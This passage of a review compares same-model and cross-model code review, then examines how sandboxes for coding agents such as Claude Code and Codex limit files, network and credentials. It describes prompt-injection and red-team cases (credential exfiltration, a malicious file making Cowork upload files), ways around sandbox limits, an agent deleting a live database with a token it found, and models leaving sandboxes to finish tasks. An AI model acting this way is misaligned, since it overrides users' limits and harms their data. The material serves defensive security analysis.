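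### Whether the same model misses the same faults

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that shared blind spots are especially likely when the reviewer has no outside specification, because it can then check the code only against itself.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews by one model with pairs by two different models. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. Ten were code and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

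The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from its being a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. A cheap model from another company did no better than the original model. Song also found no significant benefit from reviewing in a fresh session rather than in the conversation that produced the work, so a clean context may matter less than Osmani assumes in arguing for separate reviewers. The records for the same-model reviews are incomplete, and Song excluded one run because its findings may not have been genuine model output.

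OpenAI's reviewer is built on the same model as the Codex agent whose code it checks. Authors acted on 46% of its comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on code written by people. It also found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in people's code, and the gap grew when it had less time to reason. Both results could mean that the reviewer and Codex miss the same bugs, though Codex's remaining bugs may just be harder to find. The test can't show which explanation is right, because an earlier AI reviewer found the known bugs and people then confirmed them, which excludes any bug that every version of the model misses.

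An August post by Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, describes a study of 248,641 pull requests. AI reviewers in the study commented less on code written by their own product than on code written by a rival product. They may have missed more problems in that code, or raised fewer pointless objections to a familiar style.

Asking the same reviewer again seems to add little. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 reviews, it reached the same verdict every time. This fits Han's argument about correlated checks, but with only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.

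Studies of this kind are easy to get wrong. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) withdrew one result, a highly significant difference between two review systems, because it had measured them differently.

A review can also help by telling the coding agent what to fix. In a July post, Vaughan (2026) describes SWE-Review, in which a reviewer agent examines a patch and the coding agent then revises it. With the same coding model, this raised the share of bugs fixed by 29.4 percentage points in the best case. The loop also uses extra model calls, and a second attempt without any review might have produced part of the gain.

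## Sandboxes: what they enforce and what tests of them show

People and classifiers both let some dangerous commands through, and a sandbox can limit the damage when they do. How much it helps depends on where its limits are, which parts of the agent they cover, and what the agent can still do inside them.

### Why files and the network both need limits

Suppose the login project's test files contain hostile code. If the sandbox restricts file writes but not network access, the code can read a password and send it to the attacker. If it restricts network access but not file writes, the code can add commands to the script that a terminal runs at startup, and those commands will run outside the sandbox the next time the user opens a terminal. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, therefore argues that neither limit works without the other.

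Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise that shows why the company doesn't rely on the model to refuse. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that mixed routine instructions with one to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt. Defences against prompt injection had little to detect, because the request came from the user. The exercise repeated a single prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate for such attacks. A network limit would have blocked the transfer every time unless it allowed that server.

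### How the operating system enforces the limits

Programs open files and network connections by sending requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox makes the kernel refuse some of these requests. On macOS, both Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, a built-in framework that checks requests against a set of rules. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, which starts a command with its own restricted view of the computer's files. For example, the project folder might be writable while everything else is read-only.

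The limits also apply to any program that the command starts. When the orchestrator in the login task runs the tests, the test runner starts the project's code, which may start other programs, and the same limits apply to them all. A filter that inspects the text of a command can't limit what those programs do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent whose harness blocks the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python.

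For the network, Claude Code uses a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections. Anthropic's documentation describes the process:

1. A command inside the sandbox asks for a connection, for example to download a package. It has no direct route to the network, so the request goes to the proxy.
2. The proxy compares the host's name with a list of permitted hosts, which starts empty.
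3. If the host is on the list, the proxy makes the connection.
4. If it isn't, what happens depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt. In auto mode, the proxy refuses and Claude can run the command again with the host named. The action classifier then reviews the command and the host together, and an approval lasts only for that command.

The proxy relies on the host name the command supplies and by default doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so data can still leave through a permitted host. In one case, a malicious file made Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers. The proxy let the upload through because Cowork needs those servers. Anthropic now has the proxy reject any credential except the session's own. It concludes that permitting a host means permitting everything anyone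 can do through it, which is a good reason to avoid broad entries such as github.com.

### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Seatbelt and bubblewrap are process sandboxes, which restrict programs in the user's existing environment. A container gives programs their own files and tools but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. An agent in a container or virtual machine can access a host folder only if someone mounts it, which makes it available inside.

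| | Shared with the host | Main cost | Usual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, installed tools and, by default, most readable files | Some tools fail inside it | Work on a developer's own computer |
| Container | Kernel and mounted folders | Building and maintaining a copy of the working environment | Team environments, automated builds, unattended runs |
| Small virtual machine | Hardware and mounted folders | Starting a whole operating system | Untrusted code, cloud sessions, strict security policies |

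A virtual machine gives the strongest separation, because a flaw in the kernel inside it doesn't directly expose the host's kernel. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a separate kernel where possible. It requires only three controls, all of which a process sandbox can enforce: restricting network access, blocking writes outside the project, and blocking writes to configuration files everywhere.

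Coding agents mostly start with process sandboxes because they are convenient. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* notes that many developers have customized their laptops, that reproducing those setups in a container takes work, and that some tools run only on the host. Virtual machines also have less obvious drawbacks. In an early version of Cowork, the agent couldn't run at all when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside it and kept only code execution inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor what happened in the virtual machine.

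Stronger isolation does not protect the resources a user gives the agent access to. Anthropic warns in its comparison of these methods that an agent can still damage a project folder mounted as writable and, if it has network access, leak anything it can read.

### What Claude Code and Codex cover

The two products have similar limits but differ in when those limits apply and which parts of the harness they cover. The table shows their standard settings according to documentation from the second half of 2026, except for some Codex details from June.

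| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Project, added folders, a temporary folder | Project and temporary folders |
| What commands can read | Nearly everything the user can | Nearly everything the user can |
| Network | No hosts until someone approves them | Off |
| Built-in file tools | Outside the sandbox | Inside the sandbox |
| Outside tool servers (MCP) | Outside the sandbox | Separate controls |
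| If the sandbox can't work as configured | Runs commands without it if it can't start | Refuses to run the command |
| On Windows | Only inside WSL2, a Linux environment | Its own Windows sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Its file tools follow permission rules instead, so a user who hides a password file from shell commands also needs a rule to stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Tool servers on the user's machine and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set moments) have the user's full access. To restrict all of these, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program, and says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work.

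Codex's coverage is somewhat wider. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, its limits apply to built-in file operations and to tools such as Git and test runners. But tool servers, app connectors and browser use have their own controls, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Turning on network access in Codex also allows connections to any host unless the user adds rules for particular hosts. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes stricter limits for the company's own staff, with a company-wide list of permitted hosts and required approval for unfamiliar ones.

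Both products let a command run again outside the sandbox if it fails inside. In Claude Code, this normally requires a prompt in manual mode or the classifier's approval in auto mode. If the user has already allowed the command, however, it can run again outside the sandbox without a new prompt. A stricter setting turns these retries off.

Some files inside the project need extra protection because a command that could edit the harness's settings could give itself more permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from changing its settings, its subagent definitions, its list of tool servers, shell startup files, and Git's configuration and hooks. Codex makes the .git, .codex and .agents folders read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

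No list of protected files can cover every program that might later run something from the project. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code formatter. An agent could alter the project's copy of Prettier, which Git usually ignores. If the user's editor runs that copy on each save, the altered code runs outside the sandbox.

Subagents don't normally have their own limits. In Claude Code, they run in the same process as the main session and under the same sandbox settings. If the user approves a host for the whole session while one subagent is working, every subagent can reach it. In Codex, subagents inherit the parent's sandbox, though a user can define a particular subagent as read-only. But OpenAI says that permission changes made during a session also apply to new subagents, whatever their definitions specify. A user who switches to full access to get past one blocked command could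 therefore remove a reviewing subagent's read-only limit without noticing.

Shared sandbox limits do little to protect subagents from each other, because malicious text can still pass between them through the project's files. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes this weakness in Codex workflows with a shared workspace, where files written in one stage become trusted input to the next. Separate sandboxes help only if the agents also use separate services. OpenAI discovered this when its supposedly isolated agents communicated through a package service.

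### The PocketOS deletion, one boundary at a time

At PocketOS, an agent found a powerful access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live database at the hosting company Railway. Each kind of limit would have affected the delete call differently.

File limits would have helped only if they hid the token. Limits on writing would not have helped, because the database was on Railway's computers. Claude Code and Codex both let commands read credential files by default, and Anthropic says Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide. Users can name files to block, but someone who has forgotten about a token won't name the file that contains it. Blocking everything outside the project, or using a container or virtual machine with only the project mounted, would have worked only if the token was stored elsewhere.

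A list of permitted hosts would have helped only if it excluded Railway. In Claude Code the list starts empty, so the first connection would have needed approval, but a developer whose software runs on Railway would have good reason to approve it. After that, the list would allow a deletion as well as a harmless status check, on the live database as well as the test one.

Claude Code can also mask a credential. Commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value when a request goes to an approved host. This protects against theft because the command never has the real token. It wouldn't have protected PocketOS if Railway was an approved host for that token, because the proxy would have put the real token in the deletion request.

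If the token had only allowed managing web domains, Railway's servers would have refused to delete the volume, however the agent got the token and whether or not the agent ran in a sandbox. Requiring confirmation would also have stopped the call, if only a person could give it.

### Credentials, separate accounts and undo

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any credential in its environment. A credential is therefore safest if it never enters the environment. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox. Git gets a limited credential, and a proxy adds the real token only after checking each request, for example that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch. In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI makes secrets available while the environment installs its software and removes them before the agent starts,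 so the agent can't run tests that need them.

Short-lived credentials reduce the danger from forgotten tokens. In Cowork, each session gets its own limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's other access. A forgotten token is useless once it expires, but a short lifetime doesn't prevent misuse during the session, and damage can happen quickly, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

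Separate accounts for testing and production protect against mistakes that nobody anticipates, such as the wrong database address that led to the loss of 22 tables in July. When a task requires real data, read-only access is much safer than write access.

Restoring an earlier state helps when a sandbox fails to prevent damage. Git can restore files it tracks, but not installed packages, databases or files it ignores. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing* describes Sprites, a service that runs agents in small virtual machines and can save and restore the whole environment, including installed software. Snapshots should be stored where the agent can't delete them. Codex protects Git's history by making it read-only, though this also prevents an agent from committing inside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only Git's hooks and configuration, so an agent can commit but could also damage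 the history.

### A filesystem built for agents

Zhong and colleagues propose building undo and permissions into the filesystem. They began with 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They labelled 100 by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed the results.

Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved writing, 39% deleting and 17% leaking secrets. Among cases where the researchers knew the outcome, 40% led to some permanent loss. Harm reached beyond the project in 42% of cases, so a sandbox that allows all writes inside the project would do nothing to stop the harm in more than half of them. Like figures from other public incident reports, these shares don't describe ordinary sessions.

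Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that sits between the agent and the real files:

1. YoloFS stages every change, which means that it stores the change separately. The agent works with the changed files as if they were real, while the originals stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot.
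3. If a command tries to use a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. The user can allow or refuse once, or make a lasting rule.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't do this itself.

Snapshots usually make a filesystem slower as they accumulate. YoloFS avoids this by keeping its history in a log, separate from the current state, so opening a file doesn't require searching through old versions. Each snapshot is a marker in the log, and YoloFS goes back to one by replaying the relevant entries. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, it ran about as fast as the ordinary filesystem, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds to apply changes to more than 100,000 files.

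The test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 without YoloFS failed ten of the tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script's deletion of the source code. Those changes were still only staged, so a user could have rejected them.

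That last safeguard depends on careful review by people, who missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A list that includes "deleted: source folder" should be easier to judge than a command, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test it with real users. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage was easy to spot.

They also ran 112 simple file operations, such as copying or deleting a single file, to measure how often each system interrupted the user.

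| System | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS roughly halved Claude Code's interruptions but had no advantage over Codex, whose sandbox is on by default. Claude Code's sandbox appears to have been off, as it is by default, so the comparison with Claude Code doesn't show whether YoloFS interrupts users less than that sandbox would. Codex needed more tool calls because it tried commands inside its sandbox first and reran them outside when they failed. The test software approved every request, so the completion rates are for a user who never refuses.

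YoloFS also has limits that any filesystem would have. It can't undo the deletion of a database at another company or the theft of a password. In an orchestrated system, staging can keep the unfinished edits of parallel subagents apart, but someone still has to combine them, which carries the same risk of integration failures as combining separate working copies.

### Fewer prompts and blocked work

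The most widely quoted benefit of sandboxes is convenience. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It doesn't explain how it measured this, but the figure is plausible, since about 93% of the Codex actions in OpenAI's internal example stayed inside the sandbox. Neither number measures how much harm sandboxes prevent. Fewer prompts might help people pay attention to the ones that remain, but neither company reports testing this.

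NVIDIA recommends asking the user to approve each exception to the sandbox's limits every time, so that one approval doesn't cover many later actions, as it does when approvals last a whole session. But this brings back the repeated prompts that people stop reading. Limits that rarely need exceptions would be better than either kind of approval.

Sandboxes also stop legitimate work. Anthropic lists several common tools that fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, including Docker. Most programs that connect to databases fail even if the host is on the list of allowed hosts, because they don't use the proxy. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't connect directly to a server running on the same computer. If login tests need a local database, the suggested fix is to run them outside the sandbox, where they have no file or network limits. This is risky because hostile code can easily run during tests.

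Zhong and colleagues classified 41 of their 290 reports as cases where a sandbox didn't fit the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests, builds or access to graphics processors, while others allowed harm inside their limits. The researchers found that repeated requests to leave the sandbox lead users to turn it off completely. The reports don't show what share of ordinary tasks a sandbox blocks.

### Flaws found and fixed

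Researchers have repeatedly found ways around these limits, mostly through the software that surrounds the sandbox.

In August 2025, Check Point reported that Codex would start tool servers named in a project's files without asking the user. OpenAI fixed this in 13 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap*. Claude Code had a similar problem because it read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, but Anthropic changed the order.

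ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants. A link inside a project could cause an agent to write to a file outside the project. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but current versions of Claude Code check where such links lead.

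Vendors used the same argument when Forever Security reported flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, opening a file from a malicious project could expose other files on the computer. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the tools first ask users to trust a project, although Anthropic accepted a report from another company. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) quotes a Forever researcher who says everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise. People rarely refuse permission prompts, so he is probably right that this one offers little protection. Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October.

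A virtual machine doesn't prevent flaws of this kind either. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines and keeps credentials outside them. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that a changed third-party add-on could still cause credentials to be sent to a destination the user hadn't approved. The fault was in the software that handled the credentials, so the agent didn't need to escape from the virtual machine. Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026.

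Anthropic draws the same lesson from its own products. The virtual machine software and the operating system's mechanisms have been dependable, but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed. Models sometimes leave a sandbox to finish a task, as Anthropic has observed with Claude. These reports show where sandboxes tend to be weak, but the number of published flaws depends on how hard researchers looked, so it can't be used to rank the products.
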